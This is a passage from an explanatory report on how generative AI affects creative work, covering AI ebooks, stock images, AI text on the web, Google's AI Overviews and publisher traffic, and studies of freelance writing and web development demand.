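Checking can also take longer with AI. A writer who has read the data sheet to write a description already knows most of what the sheet contains, but someone checking an AI draft has to read both the sheet and the draft. The invented example below shows the hours for the forty product descriptions.

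| Stage | By hand | AI with a quick check | AI with a full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and selling points | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Drafting | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checking | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Client's changes and approval | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 10 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

AI cuts drafting time by 92%, but the whole job takes only 55% less time with a quick check and 35% less with a full one. The full check takes three minutes longer per description, which costs $3 at $60 an hour. If an undetected error costs the shop $50 in refunds and lost sales, the extra checking saves money only if it catches an error the quick check would miss in more than 6% of descriptions.

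Good figures for that error rate are hard to find. Noy and Zhang left factual accuracy out of their tasks because fact-checking open-ended research would have cost too much. The lower return rate in the retail experiment suggests that serious errors in the AI descriptions were not common enough to outweigh the descriptions' benefits, although customers keep some products that disappoint them.

Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes how reporters at Cleveland.com and its sister newspaper, the Plain Dealer, send their notes to an "AI rewrite specialist", who uses a version of ChatGPT to turn them into articles. The specialist and the reporter both check the result. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, says that reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have gained an extra day for reporting.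 The net saving is smaller, because the newsroom now employs someone to do the rewriting.

Atassi, an editor describing her own project, says that AI makes mistakes, most often in quotations, but that none has reached publication. She gives no error rate. By contrast, reporters using an earlier set of tools at the same newsroom spent more time typing than ever, because the software turned up more stories than the editors expected.

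Editors may also need to add details that a fluent AI draft leaves out. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared articles by the same reporters and found that those containing AI text had fewer specific details, vaguer references to time, and loftier language. Adding a missing detail takes longer than fixing a sentence because someone has to find out what happened.

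### How readers respond to AI content

Disclosing that AI made an ad can reduce clicks by more than using AI increased them. In the New York University and Emory research, AI-created ads got up to 19% more clicks without a label, but disclosure reduced clicks by 31.5%, a drop also reported in The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. At those rates, an AI ad that gets 119 clicks for every 100 on the human version would get about 82 with a label. Advertisers therefore have a financial reason not to disclose AI use unless the law or a platform requires it.

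Readers may dislike AI itself or the flaws they associate with it. The Taboola results could support either explanation, since the ads were unlabelled, yet images that looked like AI did no better than human ones. Peruta's result suggests a difference in quality, because people responded less well to AI ads they had not recognised as AI.

Labels seem to matter less for news pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photo or a similar AI image, with or without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average. But participants were poor at remembering where the picture came from, so some may not have noticed the label.

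There is still little evidence on whole articles. *AI in the Newsroom*, a trial at a regional newspaper, randomly assigns readers to articles from different sources, including journalists and language models. It is due to run until August 2027. For headlines, Media Minute's *Rules Of AI Engagement* reports little difference in clicks between AI-assisted and original versions tested directly against each other in the first half of 2025. The data come from Chartbeat, which sells headline testing.

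### From a short task to a whole job

AI has had less effect on work that depends on other people, which takes up much of the time outside drafting. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave half of 6,000 workers an AI tool built into their email, document and meeting software for six months. Those who used it spent three fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 25%. Activities that required coordination with colleagues changed much less. Similarly, an agency using AI still has to wait for a client's approval.

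Experiments also reward speed more than most jobs do. Noy and Zhang paid participants for the quality of each piece, which gave participants good reason to finish quickly and submit whatever would score well. A salaried employee may gain more from visible effort or a recognisable personal style. Work for a regular client also requires knowledge of earlier projects, which participants in a half-hour task don't need. For these reasons, Noy and Zhang expected somewhat smaller gains in real jobs.

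Newer models may do better than these studies suggest. The 2023 experiments tested GPT-3.5 and early image generators, and even Ju and Aral's agent relied on a 2024 model. GPT-3.5 could not look up facts, while current chatbots can search the web and work from a data sheet, so checking may now take less time. Companies can also train models on their own results. In a ten-week test on Facebook with about 35,000 advertisers, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that ads from a model trained on users' clicks had a 6.7% higher click rate than those from an earlier AI model. Studies that found AI and human ads tied in 2023 or 2024 are therefore weak evidence that the two perform equally well today.

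## What happens to paid content when producing it becomes cheap?

Cheaper production could reduce what writers and artists earn if more works compete for the same attention, each piece sells for less, or clients buy fewer hours of work. Researchers have measured the growth in supply well, especially for books. They have some evidence that individual works now earn less, little evidence on prices, and almost none on paid hours.

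### Three times as many books

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted new English-language ebooks on Amazon. Monthly releases stayed near 100,000 from 2020 to mid-2022 and exceeded 300,000 in late 2025. Growth was fastest in travel, where the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022.

They also ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through a detector from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. The share of new books with AI text was close to zero through 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. The release counts provide a check on the detector. If all the growth since 2022 came from AI, two thirds of new books would contain AI text in a month with 300,000 releases instead of 100,000, which is close to the share the detector found.

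Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book, which may have little to do with literary merit. Their main measure is the number of customer ratings, which tracks sales closely. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so they projected each book's total to six years after release. AI books collected 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. AI books also had worse sales ranks, and their average star rating was 0.2 lower.

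Average quality therefore fell, but the number of fairly popular books rose. Suppose 1,000 books come out in a month and 10% find a reasonable audience. If releases triple and the share drops to 5%, readers have 150 such books instead of 100. Reimers and Waldfogel found this pattern outside the top 200 releases in each category and month. Within the top 200, faster growth in releases brought no detectable improvement.

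#### The benefit to readers

To value the extra choice, they used a standard model of demand called a nested logit, in which people choose between the available books and buying none. Consumer surplus, the benefit to readers beyond what they pay, is proportional to

ln[1 + (Σⱼ e^(δⱼ ÷ (1 − σ)))^(1 − σ)]

Here δⱼ is the appeal of book j, inferred from its ratings, and σ measures how readily readers swap one book for another. If σ is close to 1, a new book mostly takes readers from existing ones and adds little.

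Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised the surplus from a year's releases by 0.4% in 2023 and 7.2% in 2025, compared with the surplus from non-AI books alone. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% under other plausible values of σ. The abstract of the latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, gives no percentage and says that surplus rose "only modestly".

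Even a modest gain may be an overestimate. The model ignores the time readers spend sorting through bad books, so an extra book can never make them worse off. The calculation also assumes that nobody would have written any of the AI books by hand, although some of their authors were publishing before ChatGPT.

#### Established authors

Much of the quality gap comes from who uses AI. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by returning authors. The returning authors who used AI most had been less successful before. In 2023, AI books received 89% fewer ratings than other books, but only 35% fewer than the same author's books without AI.

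Reimers and Waldfogel find that authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022 have released more books since 2024, and the latest version of their paper adds that these authors' output without AI held steady. The researchers conclude that AI has not displaced these authors. But they measured how many books the authors released, and an author can publish as much as before while earning less from each book.

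### Less revenue per book

There is some evidence that this has happened in self-published fiction. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, 2026) matched 14,419 novels self-published on Amazon from January 2023 to March 2026 to daily sales records, and ran the full text of each through Pangram's AI detector. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but earned 11% of the revenue.

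As with new apps, supply grew faster than demand. The number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. This comparison exaggerates the decline because the sample contains no books from before 2023. Every book was new in the first quarter, while later quarters included older books whose sales had probably faded.

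A fairer comparison counts only each book's sales up to 90 days after release. By that measure, revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so the decline can't be due only to poorly selling AI books pulling down the average.

The losses were larger in genres with more AI books. In fantasy and horror, where AI books appeared last and were least common, revenue per book rose by 35% for books without AI text. Human-written books also had a smaller lead in genres where more titles were on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which lets readers try another book at no extra cost.

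This pattern is consistent with crowding-out but doesn't prove it. A fashion for fantasy novels would produce much the same pattern, and revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell. Reimers and Waldfogel counted ratings across all categories and found that interest in human-written books stayed roughly constant. Self-published genre novelists may be losing income while most other authors are not.

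Some AI books sell very well. By the second quarter of 2026, books with substantial AI text accounted for about 20% of sales in the sample. Eight of them, published under one pen name, grossed $1.7 million before Amazon's cut.

### Stock images and illustrations

Human creators seem to have fared worse in stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses buy for websites and ads. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large marketplace that announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images. According to the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), the marketplace required artists to label AI images and barred these images from some of its markets. Goldberg and Lam could therefore identify AI images without a detector, and they used the markets without AI as a comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis.

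Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that after AI images arrived in a marketplace, the total number of images for sale rose sharply, while the number made by people fell sharply. Buyers chose AI images over human-made ones, and the quality and variety of images for sale increased. Goldberg and Lam conclude that AI is likely to crowd out people and firms that don't use it.

The number of images does not measure anyone's income, and some of the fall in human-made images may be due to artists switching to AI. If other artists moved their work to the markets where AI was banned, the comparison would exaggerate the fall.

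Stock images may be easier to replace than books because buyers rarely care who made an image. A plumber who needs a picture of a tap will take any good one, while a reader may wait for a particular novelist's next book.

Evidence from Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, also suggests that some work is easier to replace. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied artists who did not adopt AI as a main tool. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators posted significantly less, but comic artists were less affected. Unlike a single illustration, a comic needs a consistent style across pictures. Viewers also bookmarked fewer illustrations, so illustrators had less to gain from posting.

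### How much of the web is AI-written?

Three recent estimates of AI text on the web use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers 5.1 million pages in all languages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, covers a sample of 490,000 English pages. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles.

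| Source | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026, dated after ChatGPT's launch | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50%, counting only articles that are mostly AI |

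AI text makes up a larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole, because many existing pages are older than ChatGPT. But that can't explain why two studies of English pages, a month apart, put the AI share at 10% and 33%.

#### Detector error

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers handled errors. A detector flags some human text by mistake and misses some AI text. If p is the true share of AI pages, s is the share of them that the detector catches, and f is the share of human pages it wrongly flags, then

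flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and therefore

p = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Bestvater and colleagues reported the flagged share without this correction. They used an open model from Pangram, for which the Pew Research Center puts f at around 1%. Visokay and colleagues used the same model and estimate that it flags about 72.5% of fully AI-written English text. With those values, Pew's flagged share of 10% becomes (10 − 1) ÷ (72.5 − 1), or about 13%.

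The rest of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about two fifths of the archive. They also used a more sensitive setting, which flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and probably caught more lightly edited text.

Visokay and colleagues' interval for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks more precise than the evidence allows. Nobody has a large set of ordinary web pages known to contain AI text, so the researchers had to estimate how much AI text their detector catches from test collections of essays, news and other writing. In these tests, it caught only 36% of AI text in languages other than English, so small errors in that rate have a large effect on the result. They ran a second detector on English pages, but it was close to useless there according to their model's estimates.

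The studies also seem to disagree about the trend, though they could both be right. Graphite reports that the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages is rising faster than before. If half of new articles contain AI text, the total share keeps rising as they accumulate. Visokay and colleagues also count shop and business pages.

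#### Who publishes the figures

Graphite, a marketing agency, suggests that AI articles stopped gaining ground because they perform badly in search. That explanation favors its own business, since it sells marketing help to companies that might otherwise use a chatbot. The three detectors it used came from Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, which all gain business when people worry about AI text.

Graphite published its data and error tests, but the tests were easy. They checked whether the detectors caught articles written by three AI models, and didn't include AI drafts that people had edited. Pangram's detector missed 1.4% of the articles. Visokay and colleagues' figures imply that a newer commercial version of it missed about 13% on a harder public benchmark.

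The academic studies have no such sales interest, but both book studies and the other two web studies also rely on Pangram's detectors, so a flaw in those detectors could affect all of them.

A high share of AI text does not show that writers lost work. Visokay and colleagues found that about four fifths of the growth came from sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. A roofer whose site now contains AI text may have written the previous text personally or had no site.

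### AI answers in search

AI can also reduce demand for writers by keeping readers away from the pages whose revenue funds the writing. ProMarket explains that visits from search engines bring publishers advertising revenue and subscriptions. Google's AI Overviews, which launched across the United States in May 2024, put an AI-written answer above the usual links, so some people never click through. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries in search results.

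*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which a browser extension hid AI Overviews from some people for two weeks and left them visible to others. Among 1,065 desktop users, AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% in searches where they appeared, and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5%, PPC Land reports. Clicks on ads did not change, and people with the summaries were no more satisfied with their searches.

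The effect on a site's total traffic is smaller, because many searches show no AI Overview. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. AI Overviews became standard in the United States in 2024, but not in Germany or France. Search visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

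About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits fell by 12% to 14%. Google has since extended AI Overviews to more than 100 countries, so the loss may now be larger than the 2024 figure. Wikipedia is also unusual, since AI answers cite it often and it doesn't depend on advertising.

#### Google's reply

Publishers argue that AI Overviews use their work to keep readers on Google. Google replies that the summaries make searching easier and send people to useful pages through their links. Business Today (2025) reports that some publishers blame AI Overviews for recent falls in traffic and that Google disputes this. A publisher's own traffic figures can't show whether AI Overviews caused a fall, because readers also leave for other reasons.

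The trial's results contradict Google's claim about clicks to ordinary results and don't support its claim about satisfaction. The links in the summaries don't seem to make up for the lost clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used a month of browsing data from 900 Americans, found that people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. Some sites may still benefit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study that found more comments on Reddit after AI Overviews arrived, perhaps because the summaries often link to it.

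Regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom are examining AI Overviews, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Google plans to test new controls for publishers in the United Kingdom before offering them worldwide. In *Study*, an article for MediaCat UK, Stronach quotes the competition lawyer Tim Cowen, who objects that the rules behind the controls give publishers no way to earn money from AI use of their work.

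#### From lost visits to lost commissions

An invented example shows how fewer visits could mean less work for writers. A website pays a freelancer $300 for an article on fixing a leaking tap. The article attracts 20,000 visits, 14,000 of them from search, and earns $20 per thousand visits, or $400 in total. If search visits fall by 13%, it earns $364 and is still worth commissioning. If they fall by 40%, it earns $288, and the website stops ordering such articles.

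The measured effects on traffic are large enough to matter for articles that barely pay for themselves, but researchers have not traced how they affect commissions. Product descriptions should be less exposed, because a shop earns money from sales and can still reach customers through ads.

### Prices and paid hours

Revenue per book fell in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample because each book sold fewer copies on average, not because books became cheaper. The number of copies sold each quarter grew 7.3-fold while total revenue grew 8.9-fold, so average revenue per copy rose by about 22%.

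AI books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample cost an average of $7.93, compared with $16.53 for other books. But the two groups cover different subjects and dates, so the gap does not show that human authors have had to cut their prices.

The effect on hours is harder to see, because nobody pays a self-published novelist by the hour. Suppose a novelist spends 300 hours on a book that earns $6,000, or $20 an hour. If more competition cuts revenue by a quarter, the novelist earns $15 an hour and may work as much as before. If AI then halves the time per book, the novelist could publish two books in the same 300 hours and earn $3,500 from each, for a total of $7,000. The novelist would be better off, but the extra book would add to the competition other novelists face.

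Many authors seem to have made a similar choice. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked at 385 authors who kept publishing books with substantial AI text after their first, and found that 287 of them released more books per month than before.

Copywriters and illustrators who work on commission lose paid hours when clients stop ordering. Freelance marketplaces record those orders, which the studies of books, images and search traffic don't cover.

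## What did the first studies of freelance marketplaces find?

Freelance writers and translators lost work in the year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Most estimates of the fall in writing work range from 14% to 30%, relative to less affected kinds of freelance work. Web development work fell by 21% in one study, showed no clear change in another, and increased for established developers in a third.

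Economists first measured substitution on freelance marketplaces because clients there adjust quickly and the platforms record job posts, bids and prices. The data in these studies end between April 2023 and April 2024, so they show how clients responded to ChatGPT, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, but not to coding agents.

### Fewer job posts

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) studied 1.2 million fixed-price job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed global platform. They used an algorithm to group the posts by the skills clients requested, then compared automation-prone work (writing, engineering, and software, app and web development) with manual-intensive work (data entry, video services and audio services).

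In the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, freelance job posts for work prone to automation fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for writing fell by 30%, for software, app and web development by 21%, and for engineering by 10%. After the image generators launched, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling together fell by 17%.

Posts in the comparison group fell too. The table uses the study's averages of the logarithm of weekly posts, so equal percentage changes appear as equal differences.

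| Type of work | Change in log posts | Change minus comparison group's | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | −0.49 | −0.36 | −30% |
| Software, app and web development | −0.36 | −0.23 | −21% |
| Engineering | −0.24 | −0.11 | −11% |
| Comparison group | −0.13 | | |

This simple subtraction nearly reproduces the published estimates, which depend heavily on the comparison group. Data entry fell by 0.24, while video and audio services each fell by 0.07. As a result, writing fell by 22% relative to data entry alone, but by 34% relative to video alone. For software, the declines were 11% and 25%.

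The averages also give each of 61 countries the same weight, so total posts on the platform may have changed by a different amount.

According to the published abstract of *Who Is AI Replacing?*, the automation-prone jobs that remained were more complex and offered higher pay. In an article for Imperial College London, Zhu suspects that AI replaced the simpler, shorter jobs. Losing low-paid jobs can raise average pay even if clients pay no more for the same work. For example, if clients post 60 jobs at $50 and 40 at $200, the average is $110. If half of the $50 jobs disappear, the average rises to about $136.

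Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, used a finer classification, sorting more than three million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of skills. They do not name the platform either. With help from GPT-4o, they labelled 12 groups substitutable, meaning that a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert. They labelled 59 complementary, meaning that AI could at least halve an expert's time but a non-expert would still do the job much worse. The other 45, which they called unaffected, served as the comparison.

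Job posts for substitutable skills fell by 24% relative to posts for unaffected skills, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 37%. Posts for unaffected skills rose by 17%, so posts for substitutable skills fell by about 11% in absolute terms. The paper gives 7% because it subtracts 17 from 24. Posts for complementary skills showed no significant change overall, but demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

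The largest falls were in text for "About us" pages, at 59%, and in writing about real estate, at 52%. Blog writing fell by 20% and translation between Western European languages by 23%. Fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos did not fall significantly. Estimates for individual groups are less reliable than the overall figure, but the pattern fits what ChatGPT could do at the time. An "About us" page, for example, is short and generic, and the business owner already knows the facts that go on it.

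The fall was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to take three weeks or less. For longer jobs, the estimates were smaller and not statistically significant.

Teutloff and colleagues also checked whether the number of posts fell because freelancers were leaving the platform. The average substitutable post attracted 22% more applicants than before, relative to the unaffected group, and the total number of applicants barely changed. About as many people were competing for fewer jobs, which suggests that demand fell.

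Clients' stated budgets did not change significantly, and Teutloff and colleagues conclude that clients wanted less work but were willing to pay the same price for it. But the evidence on price is weak. The interval for the estimated change runs from a fall of about 23% to a rise of 1%, so clients may have cut their offers substantially.

### Fewer jobs and lower earnings for each freelancer

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracked freelancers rather than job posts, using the work histories of about 80,000 people on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, freelancers in writing, proofreading and copyediting took on 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, compared with freelancers in less affected occupations. The corresponding declines for freelancers in design, image editing and art after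 the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were 2.1% and 5.2%.

A 2% fall seems hard to reconcile with a 30% fall in writing posts, partly because of how the researchers calculated the percentages. Economists often measure percentage changes by comparing logarithms, but zero has no logarithm, and freelancers in the sample started no jobs in 82% of months. Researchers with data like this use a formula that can handle zeros, such as log(x + 1). When most values are zero, the result is not a true percentage change.

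Suppose 20 out of 100 writers each get a $300 job in a typical month, and that number then drops to 17.

| | Before | After | True change | Change by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 20 | 17 | −15% | −2% |
| Earnings in dollars | 6,000 | 5,100 | −15% | −16% |
| Earnings in cents | 600,000 | 510,000 | −15% | −27% |

The formula greatly understates the loss of jobs, and its estimate for earnings depends on the unit of currency. Hui and colleagues used a closely related formula, but in an appendix they also report a Poisson regression, a method designed for counts with many zeros. It estimates that writers' jobs fell by about 14%, with an interval from roughly 4% to 24%, which overlaps with the estimates from job posts. For designers, it estimates a fall of about 5%, but the interval is far too wide to be informative.

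The 14% is still likely an underestimate. Hui and colleagues collected the profiles in April 2023, so their data exclude anyone who had closed their account by then, and people who had lost all their clients were probably more likely to leave.

### Highly rated freelancers

The researchers estimated that monthly income on Upwork fell by about 13% for writers with the platform's "Top Rated" badge and by 5% for those without it. Among designers, the badge made no significant difference.

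In INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release about the study, Hui says that every 1% increase in a freelancer's past earnings brought a further 1.7% fall in monthly income. This can't be right, since someone who had earned 50% more than a colleague would then have lost an extra 85% of their income. The notes to the study's table imply an effect about a hundred times smaller, in which a freelancer who had earned twice as much as another lost about an extra 1.2% of their income.

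In their Brookings article, Hui and colleagues suggest that AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak freelancers, as it did in the writing experiments, so clients saw less reason to pay a premium. They add in the paper that highly rated freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices significantly after the AI tools arrived.

But the larger losses may also be partly due to the formula. Suppose highly rated writers have a job in 40% of months and other writers in 10%, and both groups lose a quarter of their work. The share of months with a job falls by 10 percentage points for the first group and 2.5 for the second. A formula that mostly measures whether someone had any work will show a loss about four times as large for the first group.

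The posts that Teutloff and colleagues studied do not have this problem. Demand for substitutable skills fell by 17% in posts seeking novices, 24% in posts seeking freelancers with intermediate experience and 26% in posts seeking veterans. These differences could be due to chance, so the evidence that experience did not protect writers is stronger than the evidence that the best writers lost most.

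### Translators lost work and web developers gained it

Qiao, Rui and Xiong reported the first large gain in *AI and Jobs* (2023), the working paper behind the inflection-point model. They used work histories from a platform with clients and freelancers in more than 180 countries, and compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023. Their comparison group was freelancers in construction design, where they expected ChatGPT to be of little use. They matched each translator or web developer with a construction designer who had a similar record of jobs, prices and ratings.

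| Market | Change in jobs per freelancer | Change in earnings per freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and localisation | −9% | −30% |
| Professional and business writing | −8% | −32% |
| Web development | +6% | +66% |

Qiao and colleagues argue that ChatGPT could do most of a translator's job but only parts of a web developer's, such as checking code or finding a function.

The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The percentages have the same flaw as the ones from Upwork, because about 80% of the monthly records for web developers show no web development job. If the number of developers earning $600 a month rose from 20 to 26 out of 100, their combined earnings would rise by 30%, but the log(x + 1) formula would give a rise of 47% if earnings were measured in dollars and over 90% if they were measured in cents. The estimated rise in earnings also fell to 47% when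 each market was allowed its own time trend, and to 23% when the comparison group was a weighted mix of construction designers.

For writing, Qiao and colleagues also counted completed jobs across the whole market, which avoids the problem of zeros. The total fell by 24%, three times the 8% fall per freelancer and close to the estimates from job posts. They could not count the total for web development because it had more freelancers than the platform would let them retrieve. Their study therefore shows that a sample of developers did well, but not that clients bought more web development overall.

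#### What changed with GPT-4

Qiao and colleagues separately estimated the effect of GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14, 2023. Writers lost a further 4% of their jobs and translators a further 2%, although the estimate for translators is only weakly significant. Web developers saw no change in jobs.

Information security and financial planning went from gains after the first ChatGPT to losses after GPT-4, again with weak statistical significance. The inflection-point model predicts that no market will go from losses to gains, and none did. But only three of the thirteen markets had losses after the first ChatGPT, so only those three could have contradicted this prediction. The method also attributes every change after mid-March to GPT-4, including the effect of clients gradually getting used to the older model.

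### Why the results for web development conflict

The studies measured different things, and compared them with different groups.

| Study | What it counted | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Fixed-price posts for software, apps and websites | Data entry, video and audio services | −21% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Posts for all complementary skills, including web development | Skills that ChatGPT could barely help with | −5%, not significant |
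| Qiao and colleagues | Jobs accepted by established web developers | Construction designers | +6% |

#### Posts and completed jobs

A post shows that a client was thinking of hiring someone, and on the platform Demirci and colleagues studied, only about 25% of posts led to a job. If posts fell from 1,000 to 790, there would still be 250 jobs as long as the success rate rose to about 32%. That could happen if clients with vague ideas now try ChatGPT first and only the serious ones post.

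Zhu argues, reasonably, that job posts measure demand better than accepted jobs do, since accepted jobs also depend on the freelancers' quality and skills. But freelancers earn nothing from posts that don't result in a job.

#### Established developers and the whole market

Qiao and colleagues included only freelancers who had accepted a job before November 2022. Established freelancers can gain work in a shrinking market if others leave. For example, if 100 developers share 100 jobs a month, and then the market falls to 79 jobs and 30 developers quit, the remaining 70 get 13% more work each.

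Matching also made the sample less typical. The researchers kept only the web developers whose records resembled those of construction designers, about one in eight of the original 13,230. The typical job price was about $1,000 among the original web developers and about $600 among the matched ones. The gain is therefore not confined to developers of large, expensive systems, but it may not apply to the developers who were left out.

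#### Different kinds of work

Demirci and colleagues grouped websites with apps and other software, and excluded hourly contracts. But in Qiao and colleagues' data, web developers had at least one hourly job in more than half of the months in which they found work. Clients tend to pay by the hour when they can't specify the whole project in advance, and such projects are harder to hand to a chatbot. Demand for small fixed-price websites may have fallen while demand for open-ended projects held up.

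Teutloff and colleagues' results give this some support. Within programming, the skill groups with the largest falls involved JavaScript, HTML and CSS, the languages used to build ordinary web pages.

#### Construction design as a comparison

The choice of comparison group may affect the results most. Ten of the thirteen markets Qiao and colleagues studied, including project management, corporate law and photography, gained work relative to construction design. Although ChatGPT could not take photographs, photographers gained the most, with 24% more jobs.

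Qiao and colleagues attribute gains like these to the work's need for creativity, professional skill or human contact. But construction design, the comparison group, may have had a bad year, which would make nearly every other market appear to gain. If photographers were the comparison group instead, web developers would have had about 14% fewer jobs rather than a gain. This calculation is rough because each market had its own matched sample.

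The timing is also ambiguous. The gain for web developers appeared at full size in January 2023 and then stayed about level. Qiao and colleagues suggest this is because developers could use ChatGPT immediately, but a sudden drop in construction design over the winter would produce the same pattern.

American web developers gained about 10% more than developers elsewhere, while American and foreign construction designers fared about equally. This difference is harder to explain by a slump in construction design. Qiao and colleagues think Americans had better access to ChatGPT and were more familiar with it, which would fit a real gain in productivity.

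The most likely explanation is that clients posted fewer small software and web jobs while some established developers kept or increased their work. There is no firm evidence from this period that total demand for freelance web development rose.

### Could something else explain the losses?

All four studies assume parallel trends. The researchers tested this in several ways, with more convincing results for writing than for web development.

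#### Similar trends before ChatGPT

Hui's, Teutloff's and Qiao's teams each plotted how the gap between their groups changed before ChatGPT's launch and found no consistent trend. Teutloff's team also ran a placebo test, using only data from before the launch and treating May 30, 2022 as the launch date, and found no effect.

Demirci and colleagues excluded social media marketing, search engine optimisation and statistical analysis because their earlier trends did not match the comparison group's. Such exclusions can bias a result, but the researchers found that putting these categories back made little difference. They also left out translation because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it.

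Parallel trends before the launch cannot rule out that something else changed when it happened, so they do not settle the question about construction design.

#### Effects on the comparison group

AI may have affected the comparison groups as well. Hui and colleagues acknowledge this for ChatGPT and argue that it would make their estimate too low. They consider their results for image generators less affected by this problem, because those tools affected a narrow set of occupations. Teutloff and colleagues placed most graphic design in the unaffected group because ChatGPT could not generate images when it launched. Their results barely changed when they removed all graphic design.

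Spillovers can also make an estimate too high. If a shop owner writes product descriptions with ChatGPT and spends the savings on a video, the platform loses one writing job and gains one video job. The difference between the two groups then grows by two jobs, although AI replaced only one. Some of the 17% rise in unaffected posts could come from this kind of spending, but none of the studies measured how much.

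#### The technology slump

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT arrived. Online freelancing had a similar boom and decline. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025) collected 1.8 million posts from January 2022 to April 2024 on Freelancer.com, another large marketplace. Their totals imply about 2,600 posts a day before ChatGPT's launch and 1,900 a day afterwards, a fall of 28%. Posts mentioning generative AI increased but made up only 1.7% of the total after the launch.

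This decline includes any effect of AI, so it does not measure the slump alone. Difference-in-differences removes a slump that affects all kinds of work equally. But when technology companies cut their budgets, they probably cancel more software projects than data entry or video editing. If so, Demirci and colleagues' estimate for software includes some of the slump.

Demirci and colleagues excluded blockchain and cryptocurrency jobs because an industry downturn was clearly affecting demand for them. They also compared job posts with Google searches that combined "ChatGPT" with a type of work, such as "ChatGPT writing". Posts fell more for types of work where these searches had grown more, by an additional 8% for each standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in search growth. A general slump would not obviously produce this pattern. However, people may search for "ChatGPT writing"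 because they have heard that ChatGPT writes well, whether or not they would have hired anyone.

Teutloff and colleagues point out that the United States was short of workers around the time of the launch, which may have increased demand for freelancers. They also see no reason why the business cycle would have helped unaffected and complementary skills more than substitutable ones, since all three had followed similar trends. Hui and colleagues' best argument is that two groups of workers lost work after launches that were months apart. They also compared the affected freelancers' records with those from the same months a year earlier, which controls for seasonal changes but not for a slump.

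None of the studies directly tested whether the slump among technology companies explains the declines. It probably doesn't explain the decline in writing, because a technology downturn should have reduced software work more. Instead, writing fell more than software on one platform, and on another, the complementary skills, many of them in programming, did not fall significantly. The slump could account for some of the 21% fall in web development, but nobody has worked out how much.

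### Work outside the marketplace

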